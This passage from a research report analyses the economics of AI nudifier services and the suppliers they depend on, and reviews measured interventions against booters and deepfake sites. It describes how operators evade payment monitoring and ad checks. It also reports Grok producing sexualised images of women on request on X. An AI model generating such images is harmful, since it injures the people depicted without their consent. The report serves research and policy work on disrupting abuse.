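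Asylum's figures are a better test. Booter subscriptions normally cost $10 to $300 a month, but Asylum's average customer paid $8.93 over the 18 months. An outsider who assumed a price from the middle of that range would have overestimated Asylum's revenue many times over.

The 15 per cent is the share of registered users who pay, and most visitors to a website never register. If one visitor in 20 registered, 0.75 per cent of visitors would pay, and applying the 15 per cent to all visitors would overstate revenue by a factor of 20.

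Karami and colleagues warn that Lizard Stresser's low conversion rate may have other explanations, so it doesn't establish that accepting only Bitcoin drives away nine customers in ten. The group behind the service had just attacked the PlayStation and Xbox networks on Christmas Day, and the news coverage probably led many people to register out of curiosity. The service offered no free trial, which may have put off people who wanted to test it first. The data also end after two weeks, so some users may have paid later.

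Bitcoin clearly put some customers off, since 42 of the 225 support requests asked to pay by PayPal. If all 42 had paid, the conversion rate would have risen only from 1.4 to 1.7 per cent. But others who wanted PayPal may have left without writing, so the true effect could be larger.

A business with a low conversion rate can still be large. Lizard Stresser earned more in its first two weeks than Asylum earned in an average month (just under $2,000).

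### Costs, profits and the largest affiliates

Revenue is also a poor measure of the owners' profit. McCoy and colleagues analysed the leaked accounts of RX-Promotion, which show where $7.8 million in sales went between March and September 2010.

| Item | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Affiliates' commissions | 38.1% |
| Pills and shipping | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Other direct costs | 1.9% |
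| Overheads, including staff, marketing, fines, domains and hosting | 12.8% |
| Left for the owners | 16.3% |

Domains took only 1.5 per cent of revenue, and servers and hosting 0.8 per cent. Profit varied a lot from month to month, exceeding 30 per cent in the best month. In at least one month the programme made a loss, after it could no longer take card payments for controlled drugs. Chat logs from GlavMed and SpamIt indicate that their profit was 10 to 20 per cent of revenue. Their operators also planned for the possibility that they would never receive the tenth of their revenue that payment companies held back.

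A nudifier doesn't pay for pills or postage, but it must pay for its model and computers unless it uses stolen access. Its margin could therefore be much higher or lower than a pharmacy's, and the pharmacy accounts don't show which. Those accounts are more useful for estimating commissions, since nudifiers offer affiliates rates similar to the pharmacies'.

The top 10 per cent of affiliates brought in 75 to 90 per cent of each pharmacy programme's revenue. The median GlavMed affiliate earned $292 a year, while the top five affiliates across the programmes each earned more than $1 million in twelve months. The highest earner, who made $4.6 million, advertised on the web rather than by email. McCoy and colleagues calculated that stopping the top three to ten affiliates would affect 25 to 40 per cent of a programme's revenue.

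If nudifiers' affiliates are as unequal, researchers can't estimate sales by studying a few typical promoters and multiplying. A sample of 50 would probably miss the very largest and give far too low an estimate, but if it happened to include one, the estimate would be far too high. The number of promoters is also a poor guide to sales, because hundreds of them may bring in less than one successful website does.

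### The $36 million estimate

The best-known revenue figure for nudifiers, up to $36 million a year, comes from the review that Lakatos led for Indicator. The team believed it was the first estimate of the trade's overall turnover. The estimate covers the 85 websites in the team's sample, but not phone apps or Telegram bots.

Ding and colleagues write that Indicator estimated the nudifier economy at "over" $36 million. This presents the upper end of an annual range as a minimum and omits the period. The whole trade could still exceed $36 million if apps and bots earn enough, but the review of 85 websites is not evidence that it does.

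The estimate relies on traffic, so it also depends on a conversion rate, which outsiders have to assume because they can't see the sites' sales. It is possible to work backwards and see what rate it would take to reach $36 million, which is $3 million a month. Ten leading nudifiers that Indicator tracks received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, or about 120 million a year at that pace. Their annual revenue would be:

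| Share of visits that lead to a payment | At $10 per payment | At $20 per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 0.27%, the rate at the spam-advertised pharmacy | $3.2 million | $6.5 million |
| 1% | $12 million | $24 million |
| 1.5% | $18 million | $36 million |
| 3% | $36 million | $72 million |

To earn $36 million, these ten sites would need 3 per cent of visits to result in a $10 payment, or 1.5 per cent in a $20 payment. The rest of the 85 sites add traffic, so the rate for the whole group could be somewhat lower, though probably still several times the 0.27 per cent in *Spamalytics*. Such a rate is possible because many people who visit a nudifier went looking for one and can buy again within minutes. But the traffic is also consistent with revenue of a few million dollars a year.

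The top ten sites on ISD's more broadly defined list would need a much lower rate. They get 54 million visits a month, so $3 million works out to less than six cents a visit, or a $10 payment from about 0.6 per cent of visits. Any revenue figure for "nudifiers" therefore needs a list of the sites it covers, or at least the rule for including them.

The best way to narrow the range is to measure traffic closer to the payment. Several nudifiers send customers to a checkout on a separate domain, and analytics firms may be able to estimate that domain's traffic if it is large enough. Researchers would then have to guess only what share of people who reach the checkout complete the payment. In the pharmacy databases, 65 to 92 per cent of numbered orders turned into sales. If nudifiers' customers behaved similarly, this guess would introduce uncertainty of a factor of about 1.4, compared with 20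 in the first example.

Order numbers from the three or four largest sites would help as well, since those sites have most of the customers. Payment companies could supply the most accurate totals. Lakatos found that some of the 85 sites take card payments through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech, whose records could cover several nudifiers. An operator's claims about commissions are less useful. Patane could not verify the $2.6 million claim, and it has no start date, so it can't be converted into an annual figure.

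Estimates also need updating, particularly for single sites. Clothoff's main domain had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If 0.1 to 2 per cent of visits led to a $10 payment, revenue that month would have been between about $20,000 and $400,000. The same calculation using the earlier average gives less than half as much. Over roughly the same period, the combined traffic of the ten leading sites rose by 4 per cent, so an estimate for the whole group would have changed very little.

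## Deciding which link to act on

A revenue estimate suggests how much an operator could lose, and the map of suppliers shows who could cause the loss. It is tempting to start with the supplier that serves the most sites, but that supplier may also be the easiest to replace. Five questions help to compare the links:

1. How many services depend on the same supplier?
2. How long would a replacement take, and what would it cost?
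3. Can the supplier recognise the customer as a malicious AI service?
4. Does the supplier have a legal duty, or some other reason, to act?
5. Who else would the action hurt?

Even at a chokepoint, action is practical only if the supplier can identify the malicious customers, is willing to drop them, and can do so without cutting off many honest ones.

### Why the largest supplier can be the wrong target

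Researchers who map criminal businesses often find that many of the businesses use the same few suppliers, and then recommend putting pressure on those suppliers. In *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration*, Clayton, Moore and Christin (2015) reviewed studies of this kind and argued that researchers first need to know why the businesses use the same supplier.

Many criminals may use the same supplier because it is hard to replace. In one study, about half of the unlicensed pharmacies seemed to get their drugs from at most nine production facilities, perhaps because good counterfeits require special equipment. Other reasons for sharing a supplier matter less when deciding which link to act on. Criminals may choose a registrar because it is cheap, copy a successful rival without considering the alternatives, or end up with a careless host because the careful ones have thrown them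 out.

A concentration can also come from how the data was collected. PhishTank, a public list of phishing websites, held only about 40 per cent of all phishing addresses but every one that imitated PayPal, so studies that relied on it overstated PayPal's share of the attacks. A list of nudifiers drawn from ranking articles would similarly overstate one CDN's share if the sites that pay for promotion favoured that CDN.

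Of the nudifiers on the list from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), 58 per cent use Cloudflare, probably in large part for convenience, since many lawful sites use it too. Clayton and colleagues warn that acting on such a supplier can be counterproductive. If a registrar popular for its prices turns criminals away, their costs rise slightly and they scatter among its competitors, where they are harder to track.

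The records of a criminal web host suggest that suppliers can look like a chokepoint from outside without being one. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that knowingly rented servers to criminals. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of its seized data. MaxiDed had no network of its own. It ran a marketplace where 14 merchants resold servers from 394 ordinary hosting companies. Just 15 of these companies supplied half of the servers sold for abusive uses, but they probably had no special advantage, because the merchants could have moved to the hundreds of others and the two largest merchants had only five of the 15 in common.

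The merchants would have been a better target. Two of them offered 89 per cent of the server packages that allowed abuse and made 70 per cent of the sales. Outsiders could not have known this, because customers dealt only with MaxiDed and did not know the merchants existed. In a sample of the servers' public address records, only 24 per cent listed any reseller, and none listed MaxiDed. The nudifier trade may have similar hidden suppliers, the companies that generate images for several brands. If so, a map based on domain and hosting records would miss the trade's most important link.

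MaxiDed also made little money. It kept about $281,000 from $3.4 million in sales over the seven years, before paying for staff and offices. A 9 per cent rise in its recorded costs would have eliminated this profit, and Noroozian and colleagues suggest that raising costs could put such hosts out of business. But MaxiDed lost about $306,000 in 2017 and stayed open. Its owners ran a file-sharing service on servers obtained through MaxiDed, and that service made more than $1.1 million the same year. An operator with several businesses can afford to run one at a loss, so researchers should estimate the profits of the whole operator cluster before assuming a small extra cost will close a site.

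New hosts also replace those that close. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes a market that has become more fragmented since the dominant firms fell.

### Estimating the loss

A simple formula combines a supplier's share of the trade with the time it takes to replace:

Loss = share of revenue affected × daily revenue × days to recover

Suppose that a group of nudifier sites earns $100,000 a day, split equally among them. A CDN that serves 58 per cent of the sites drops them, and they find another within a day. Separately, a payment route used by 15 per cent of the sites closes, and they need three weeks to replace it. All the figures in the table are illustrative except the 58 per cent.

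| Event | Share of revenue affected | Days to recover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CDN drops its sites | 58% | 1 | $58,000 |
| The payment route closes | 15% | 21 | $315,000 |
| The payment route closes, but half of the customers pay another way | 7.5% | 21 | $157,500 |
| The payment route closes, but the operators have a spare one ready | 15% | 1 | $15,000 |

Closing the payment route costs the operators more than five times as much as losing the CDN, although it affects about a quarter as many sites. But at $15,000 a day, losing the payment route does more damage only if it takes at least four days to replace. The five-day minimum that the spam researchers found applied to openly risky businesses, and a nudifier that poses as a flower shop may get a new account much faster.

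Researchers can measure recovery times by watching services that have already lost a supplier. Daily checks of the checkout page show when it starts taking payments again, and old DNS records show how long a site took to move between CDNs. Without such data, it is better to publish a range of days than a single loss figure.

The formula measures what the affected sites lose, and the trade as a whole may lose less. If two-thirds of the customers who can't pay at one nudifier buy from another, the trade loses only $105,000 of the $315,000. Acting against many services at once therefore works better than removing them one at a time, because customers have fewer places to go. But if several suppliers drop the same site on the same day, their effects don't add up, because the operator can look for a new CDN, domain and payment company at the same time and will be back in business once the last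 of these is in place.

Cutting off a site's revenue doesn't necessarily prevent abuse. Nudifiers typically give new users between one and five free images, so a site that can't take payments may keep producing images until the operator runs out of money or gives up. Taking the site offline stops the images at once, but perhaps only for a day. The choice of link may therefore depend on whether the goal is to protect people this week or to put the operator out of business.

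### Search, advertising and app stores

Search engines score well on most of the five questions. They brought a quarter of the visits to the ten busiest sites on ISD's list, and an operator removed from Google has no comparable replacement for it. If search visitors spend as much as other visitors, losing them would cost the group in the example $25,000 a day, and the total would exceed the loss from the payment route in 13 days. Removing a nudifier from the results hardly affects anyone else. In the UK, the Online Safety Act also requires search services to take proportionate steps against illegal content.

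The main difficulty with removing search results is recognising which ones to remove. Customers often reach nudifiers through ranking articles and hacked university pages, and the same search terms bring up news reports and advice for victims. Operators can also move to new domains and start again. Existing customers don't need a search engine, so removing results mostly reduces the number of new customers.

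Paid advertising matters mainly to new services such as Crushmate. Meta knows who pays for an advertisement, and its rules already ban nudifiers. But it also earns money from these advertisements, and operators use cloaking to get past its checks. ISD found that one advertisement ran more than 600 times in identical form between April and July 2025, and some nudifier advertisements it found seem to have stayed up for months. Stricter checks on advertisers would probably do more to keep new nudifiers out than to weaken established ones.

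The case for acting through app stores is that Apple and Google control the usual way to install an app, review each one and know the developer's account. Both already prohibit apps that make nude images without consent. But they normally take a commission on sales inside apps, so removing a popular app costs them money. ISD cites the Tech Transparency Project's finding that the nudifying apps it identified in January 2026 had earned $117 million. British law also gives the stores less reason to act than it gives search engines, because it treats the stores as ancillary services that don't have to assess the risk of illegal content. ISD wants the government to change this.

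App stores are less of a chokepoint than their size suggests, because a customer who can't find an app can still open a website. Some apps also have many honest users. Removing a face-swapping app because some people use it to make nudes would hurt its other users, and it would be fairer to make the developer block sexual images first.

### Sign-in, CDNs and registrars

Many nudifiers use Google's sign-in button, and Google can turn it off for one of them without affecting any other site. Few measures would take so little effort or do so little harm to others. But an operator can replace the button with an ordinary email and password form, perhaps within hours. Some customers might give up rather than create a new account or share their email address with a nudifier, but any estimate of how many is a guess. If 10 per cent gave up, the operator's daily loss would be small but would last as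 long as the button was missing.

CDNs are almost the reverse, since they have a large market share but operators can replace them quickly. ISD concludes that action by a few companies such as Cloudflare could disrupt much of the trade, but that they would have to act together because operators can move quickly. CDNs have reason to be cautious. They serve much of the ordinary web, and if they drop customers whenever somebody complains, people will use complaints against lawful sites they dislike.

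A CDN's information may be more valuable than its service, because the CDN has records of the customer's account and the server each site runs on. Police could use those records to find the host and perhaps the operator. Even without the records, researchers may briefly see the real host after a CDN drops a site, before the operator finds another CDN.

When a registrar suspends a domain, the operator loses more than the price of a new one. Customers' bookmarks stop working, and the site may lose its position in search results. More than half of the visits to the ten busiest sites were direct, so a suspension could hurt an established brand. An operator can limit the damage by keeping several domains and announcing the new address on Telegram. The nine sites that share an icon and IP address may be an example of an operator preparing for a suspension.

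Registrars have little reason to act against nudifiers, which don't harm them. Researchers may be able to give them one by publishing comparisons. Clayton and colleagues describe a project that showed Dutch internet providers how many of their customers had infected computers. Two providers did much worse than the others. Employees there persuaded their managers to spend more on the problem, and within months both had caught up with or overtaken their rivals. A similar comparison could show how many reported nudifiers each registrar still serves after 30 days.

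### Models and payment

AI companies are a good link to act on when a criminal chatbot is a wrapper around a commercial model. They can recognise misuse of their own models, and closing an account harms nobody else unless the account belongs to a victim whose key was stolen.

However, resellers that hold many stolen keys can replace a cancelled one immediately, and a nudifier that uses an open-weight model has no such account to lose. Where several nudifiers buy finished images from the same company, that company may be the best target, because closing it could stop them all until each finds a replacement. Clayton and colleagues report a similar dependence in online investment fraud, where three-quarters of the schemes ran on code from a single software house, Gold Coders. Researchers would first have to find the image supplier, perhaps by signing up for the programming interfaces that some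 nudifiers sell and looking for shared error messages or network addresses.

Banks have some of the strongest reasons to act, because card networks can fine them for taking on forbidden merchants. But they may not recognise a nudifier behind a decoy shop unless researchers send them evidence from its checkout page or a test purchase.

MaxiDed's records show how an operator can prepare for trouble with payments. PayPal became much harder for it to use during 2015. Around the end of 2017 it added eight cryptocurrencies, and in early 2018 it abandoned PayPal. By the time of the police action, Bitcoin had brought in $1.3 million of its $3.4 million in sales. But people who rent servers for crime are probably more used to Bitcoin than someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, so a nudifier forced to take only cryptocurrency might lose a larger share of its customers.

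The intermediaries that charge a customer's card and pay the nudifier in cryptocurrency deserve particular attention. They need a bank and access to the card networks, and could lose both. If the nudifier is their customer, they can identify it. Identifying it is harder if the buyer buys the coins and then sends them on, because the intermediary may see only an address. British regulators could press intermediaries to check who is being paid, but ISD notes that it is uncertain whether the Online Safety Act's powers to disrupt a service's business apply to cryptocurrency firms.

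When customers pay with Telegram's in-app Stars, Telegram is in a better position to act than a bank, because it knows which bot received them. It could freeze the Stars as well as delete the bot. Deleting the bot alone seems to achieve little, since some operators use the bot's description to direct customers to its replacement.

Police may also find intermediaries less attractive targets than researchers do. Clayton and colleagues point out that where promotion depends on the number of arrests or solved cases, closing many small sites may help officers' careers more than pursuing one payment processor. A force that wants to use payment as a chokepoint may have to change how it measures success.

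To reduce operators' income, search results and payment intermediaries look like the best places to start. Action against either can cost an operator weeks of sales and be narrow enough to spare most other businesses. Cutting off sign-in is also worthwhile because it takes few resources. I would give CDNs a lower priority than their share of sites suggests and use them mainly as a source of information.

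### What customers do instead

All of these measures assume a business that needs income. Spam for pills would stop if nobody could profit from it, but some people make sexual images of others without being paid. In their case, the daily revenue in the loss formula is zero, so the loss is zero no matter which supplier acts.

The clearest examples are on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where users post a photograph and ask others to turn it into a sexual image for free. Cui and colleagues found their 24,105 items there in 41 days, from late January to early March 2026, nearly 600 a day. Requests for images of non-celebrities outnumbered those for celebrities by almost three to one. The producers mostly used open-weight models. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for more than 40 per cent of the images, and a model called Wan for two-thirds of the videos.

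Other users learn to make the images themselves. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 posts from June to November 2025 in a long-running discussion on a different 4chan board. Experienced members shared guides, models and small add-on files that let a model reproduce a particular person, sometimes from as few as 20 photographs. Three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to make images on their own. Someone who has downloaded those tools doesn't need a host, a payment company or an account with an AI company.

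Mainstream marketplaces offer a paid alternative. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman found 593 listings for sexual AI content on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Of these, 82.8 per cent offered something buyers could use for deepfakes, such as face-swapping or a custom model. Only about eight listings (1.4 per cent) required photographs of real people. Many of the others probably sell invented characters, since more than half mentioned OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Fiverr bans sexual material and can delete a listing, but a bank can't cut off these sellers without cutting off Fiverr's other freelancers.

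The largest substitute may have been Grok, a mainstream chatbot. Users on X replied to women's photographs and asked it to undress the women. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. The number of images may differ from the number of requests, and a keyword search can include harmless posts. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That is about 270,000 a day, more than 400 times the daily output they found on 4chan, although "sexualised" also covers images that aren't nude.

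In this case a single company could change the product, and there was no specialised service to cut off. The company limited Grok's image tools to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further safeguards on 14 January. ISD still found more than 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March, though Grok seemed to have stopped fulfilling them. The public outcry gave the company a reason to act that the host of a little-known nudifier may never have.

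It is harder to tell how many people move to these substitutes because of action elsewhere. After Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018, many members moved to Mr.DeepFakes, according to Ding and colleagues. The evidence is less clear for Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which removed models of real people in May 2025. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in posts about such resources on 4chan in July and August, and suggest that the activity may have moved there. But their data begin on 9 June, so they can't compare this rise with the level of posting before the removal.

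The Fiverr study has a similar problem. About 75 per cent of sellers of sexual AI content had joined in 2025, compared with 28 per cent in the mainstream categories. Mr.DeepFakes closed in May of that year, so some sellers may have come from there. Others may have joined because the tools had improved and people would pay.

### Whether extra effort deters people

A determined person can always find another way, but most customers may not be that determined. People who act on impulse may give up if they have to install software, learn to use it and find a suitable model.

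The 4chan data give some support to this view. In the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image (0.4 per cent) got one in reply. The true share is probably higher, because a program sorted the posts and somebody could post an image without replying directly to the request. Users of the Adult Requests board may also be more willing to make images. Still, a person who has lost access to a paid nudifier can't count on a stranger to make the images instead.

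Making the images at home takes suitable equipment as well as skill. According to Cui and colleagues, a common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a video model needs 24, which is more than many users have. Users can rent a machine by the hour instead, but then they again rely on a supplier and have to make a payment.

The contrast between Grok and 4chan also suggests that effort matters. When a one-line reply was enough, people made hundreds of thousands of requests. The comparison isn't controlled, since X has far more users than 4chan and news coverage drew attention to Grok, but it fits the idea that many people will do this only when it is easy.

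Small changes in reward seem to affect promoters too. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments on six Reddit forums that mentioned a commercial nudifier, and two-thirds contained a referral link. Mentions of the most popular service fell sharply in October 2025, when it changed its terms to let it cancel users' credits. Most later mentions were complaints about lost credits. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that many of these promoters were working for small rewards and stopped when the rewards became uncertain.

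The argument is weakest for people who become part of a community. Medeiros and colleagues tracked 71 named users who began posting sexual images after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had earlier exchanged posts with a member who gave technical help. The sample is small, and users who already wanted to learn may have sought out those members. But one person who learns can make images for many others, as the most active producer on the Adult Requests board did. If closing a nudifier turns even a few of its customers into producers, some of the benefit of closing it is lost.

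Pressure on suppliers is therefore most useful against casual users, who probably make up most of the paid trade's customers. It does little to stop someone who is determined to humiliate an ex-partner and has the tools at home. In the UK, creating such an image or asking for one is an offence whichever tool someone uses, so the law also covers free requests on 4chan. More than 95 per cent of the posts in the discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied were anonymous to other users, but 4chan records its users' IP addresses, which the police can request.

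## What happened when links were cut

Researchers can test an estimate of what an operator would lose without a supplier only when somebody cuts that supplier off. Booters and sellers of counterfeit goods have been cut off from suppliers many times. This has begun to happen to AI services too, though few researchers have measured the results.

### How to measure an effect

A day after a registrar suspends a nudifier's domain, the operator may be back on a new one, or the customers may have moved to a rival. To find out whether the suspension worked, researchers need a baseline of normal activity from the weeks before it, and they have to repeat the same observations for as long as they can afterwards. They also have to choose the right measure, because a dead checkout is evidence that paying has become harder, but not that the service is harming fewer people.

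A fall may also have nothing to do with the intervention. In some years, denial-of-service attacks drop around Christmas whether or not the police do anything. Researchers therefore compare the targeted services with ones the intervention did not affect, such as the same kind of site in another country. If activity falls equally in both groups, the intervention probably did not cause the fall.

Measuring how long payment accounts last is harder than it sounds, because some accounts are still open when a study ends. Leaving these out would make lifespans look too short, since long-lived accounts are the most likely to be still open. Researchers solve this with a survival curve. For each day on which an account closed, they work out what share of the open accounts survived that day, and they multiply the shares together. Suppose that four accounts close after 2, 3, 6 and 9 days, and that a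 fifth, opened five days before the end of the study, is still open:

Day 2: 4 of 5 survive, so the curve falls to 0.80

Day 3: 3 of 4 survive, 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

Day 6: 1 of 2 survive, 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

Day 9: none survive, so the curve falls to 0

The fifth account counts as open on days 2 and 3 and then drops out of the calculation. Treating it as closed on day 5 would have put the curve at 0.20 after day 6.

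Attacks and visits come as weekly totals, and for these researchers use an interrupted time series. They fit a model that allows for the long-run trend and the time of year, and add a term that applies only in the weeks after the event:

log(expected weekly count) = starting level + trend × week number + month effect + c × (1 in the weeks after the event, otherwise 0)

If c is −0.5, the count was e^−0.5 = 0.61 times the number expected from the trend and season, a fall of 39 per cent. The result depends on how many weeks the researchers treat as "after the event", and they choose that number partly by trying different lengths.

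### PayPal and the booters

In 2014 Karami and colleagues studied PayPal's action against booters, using software they had already written to identify the PayPal account behind a booter's checkout without paying. They ran it on 60 booters from 22 April to 7 June to establish a baseline. They then began reporting the booters' domains and accounts to PayPal, in a collaboration that also involved the FBI, and continued monitoring until 24 July. PayPal also looked for more booters itself. While it investigated an account, the owner could not withdraw or spend the money in it.

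The team analysed only 23 of the 60 booters, those whose PayPal checkout had worked at least half the time during the baseline and that used at least one PayPal account afterwards.

| | Before the reports (about seven weeks) | After the reports (about seven weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal accounts the 23 booters used | 119 | 133 new ones |
| Average life of an account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |
| Booters with a working PayPal checkout | 70–80% | About 50% within two days, then a low near 10%, then 10–30% |
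| PayPal unavailable | 20% | 63% |
| Booters that closed | – | 7 |

The survival curves for accounts before and after the reports differed significantly at the 99 per cent level, but account lifespans varied widely between booters. One booter used 22 accounts after the reports began, each for less than two days on average, and so avoided long interruptions. Another kept a single account going for 37 days.

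Most of the surviving booters switched to other payment methods. They added Bitcoin and linked to services that sell it for card payments. Some tried Google Wallet, or the virtual currencies WebMoney and Perfect Money, which were closed to customers in the United States. Others kept using PayPal but tried to avoid detection. PayPal could normally tell from the referrer which site had sent a customer, so these booters passed customers through an intermediate domain, and some changed that domain with every new account. A few made customers open a support ticket to pay by PayPal. This defeated automatic monitoring, but the operator had to activate each subscription by hand and lost customers who wanted an automatic service.

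Many booters kept opening PayPal accounts even though they kept losing the money in them. They probably would not have done this if Bitcoin had brought in as much. One defunct booter posted a notice blaming its shutdown on PayPal's repeated account closures, which had left its owners paying for servers out of their own pockets.

This is good evidence that PayPal can make a booter's payments unreliable within days. There was no comparison group, because the team reported all the accounts it found, but a drop that began within two days of the first reports is unlikely to have another cause. The choice of 23 booters probably exaggerates the drop a little, because each had to have a working checkout in the first period and some would have had payment problems later anyway. More seriously, the team did not count attacks, and customers of the seven booters that closed may have bought from others.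 Karami and colleagues also say that seven weeks was too short to tell whether the effect would last.

On 21 June 2014 the team also wrote to Cloudflare's abuse address about 15 booters, which all used Cloudflare to protect themselves from attacks by rival booters. The team had received no response by the time it published, and the booters that were still active were still using Cloudflare.

### Complaints from brand owners

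Brand owners had already tried to cut off payments to sellers of counterfeit pills and software, a campaign examined in *Priceless*, the 2012 paper by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues. A drug or software company could buy a counterfeit of its own product, identify the acquiring bank that took the money and complain to the card network. The network could then press the bank to close the seller's merchant account. The researchers made their own test purchases over the same two years, so they could compare the complaints with changes in the sellers' banks. Karami and colleagues cite the paper as demonstrating that the approach works.

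The evidence is less clear than in the PayPal case. The researchers did not control when the brand owners complained or about whom, and the researchers' own orders were an imperfect measure because some sellers turned away buyers they suspected.

The method also relied on complainants who had a trademark to protect and money for test purchases, and a woman whose photograph ends up on a nudifier has neither. A charity or regulator could complain for her, but it would first have to find the bank behind the decoy shop, then complain again whenever the operator opened a new account. Stripe closed one decoy account after Bellingcat asked about it, but Bellingcat's guide does not record how long the nudifier took to replace it.

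### Seizing domains

Police have mostly acted against domains. In December 2018 an international operation seized 15 domains, closing eight booters, and police announced three arrests. Attacks fell for a few weeks. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp and colleagues analysed traffic from internet providers and exchange points and saw one of the closed booters return on a new domain within days.

The next operation was much larger. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) had unusually good data on it for *Assessing the Aftermath*, partly because some of them had helped the police monitor and rank booters beforehand. They were not neutral, though their results do not make the operation look good.

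On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. Of the 48 booters, 23 did not return. The other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours, most of them on a domain with the same name and a different ending. In May 2023 a second wave took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first. This time all 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. Some operators had begun to avoid American suppliers. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88 per cent in the first wave to 69 per cent in the second.

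The sites returned quickly, but the replacement domains of the first wave received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the seized domains had before. Most of this estimate comes from SimilarWeb, which is also the source of most traffic figures for nudifiers, and the study includes a rare check on its accuracy. Visitors to a seized domain landed on a warning page that the researchers ran, so they could compare their own logs with SimilarWeb's estimates. The estimates were too low, but they rose and fell with the real numbers (correlation 0.81). SimilarWeb therefore seems fit for measuring whether traffic to a group of sites fell after an intervention, but less fit for measuring how many people visited.

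Vu and colleagues used four sources to find out whether there were fewer attacks. Two were networks of decoy machines that look misconfigured and record attackers' attempts to bounce traffic off them, a technique common among booters. The third was the alerts that the security company NETSCOUT receives from its customers, and the fourth was the attack totals that booters publish on their own websites. The table shows how much attacks fell after the first wave. The last two columns contain the study's regression coefficients, converted into percentages.

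| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Fall, allowing for trend and season | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy machines) | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | 3–62% |
| AmpPot (decoy machines) | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | 13–63% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks (the type most associated with booters) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | 4–26% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | 1% | 8% fall to 6% rise |
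| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | 5–20% |

The row for TCP attacks shows why the model is necessary. The raw count fell by a fifth, but trend and season accounted for almost all of that drop.

Vu and colleagues treat the modelled 2022 figures as an upper limit on what the police achieved, because two of the four sources also showed a fall at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. With that Christmas given its own term in the model, Hopscotch recorded a fall of 37 per cent, nearly as large as the one after the seizures, and NETSCOUT's UDP attacks fell by 18 per cent, slightly more than after the seizures. The other two sources showed no significant drop in 2021. The 2022 fall lasted at most about six weeks. After the second wave of seizures, no source showed a fall that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

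Attacks recovered although the seized booters did not, because customers could switch to other booters. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves. After the 2018 seizures, the big survivors had absorbed the customers of those that closed. This time they grew no faster than before, and the recovery came from new small booters. Many customers already knew of more than one booter, as a quarter of the internet addresses that reached the warning page had tried more than one seized domain.

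This is displacement, in which operators or customers move to another supplier, service or method after an intervention. It seems just as possible with nudifiers, because ranking articles list rival sites side by side.

British police had more success, for a while, by targeting customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in the UK searching for booters that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, so this result has a comparison group, which the seizures lacked. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

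Around the time of the 2022 seizures, the agency also ran fake booters that warned people who registered about the police operation and the legal consequences of buying attacks. These sites received only 7,001 visits over two months. The effect of such tactics on people's beliefs is harder to measure, but Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest and fewer claims that booters are legal on a large hacking forum than research from five years earlier had found.

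In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized domains of the DDoS-for-hire service NightmareStresser. *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (Alaska Native News, 2026), which reads like the department's own announcement, calls it one of the longest-running services of its kind. The department had already seized a domain connected to the service in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Nearly four years later the service had, by one estimate, more than 550,000 users, and prices of up to €19,999. The department worked with Canadian officials and would not say whether anyone had been arrested. The effect of the latest seizure has not yet been measured, but the service's return after 2022 is a reason to expect another.

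### Interventions against AI services

The evidence on the 2022 seizures is better than the evidence on any intervention against an AI service. Only one of the interventions in the table has a comparison group.

| Intervention | What outsiders measured | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of Mr.DeepFakes, May 2025 | Posts and new contributors on three other sites | Other sections of the same sites |
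| Meta's lawsuit over nudifier advertising, June 2025 | Advertisements found afterwards | None |
| App-store removals, by June 2026 | The same searches in March and June | None |
| San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google, July 2026 | Nothing yet | None |
| EU ban, from 2 December 2026 | Whether ten sites worked on the first day | None yet |

Microsoft seized a website central to Storm-2139 and described how members reacted, but it gave no count of abusive images before and after the seizure. This case is therefore also an announcement rather than a measurement of the effect.

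#### The end of Mr.DeepFakes

Mr.DeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025, after a provider withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the two events as one because they came too close together to separate their effects. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board and in the relevant sections of two other, unnamed websites.

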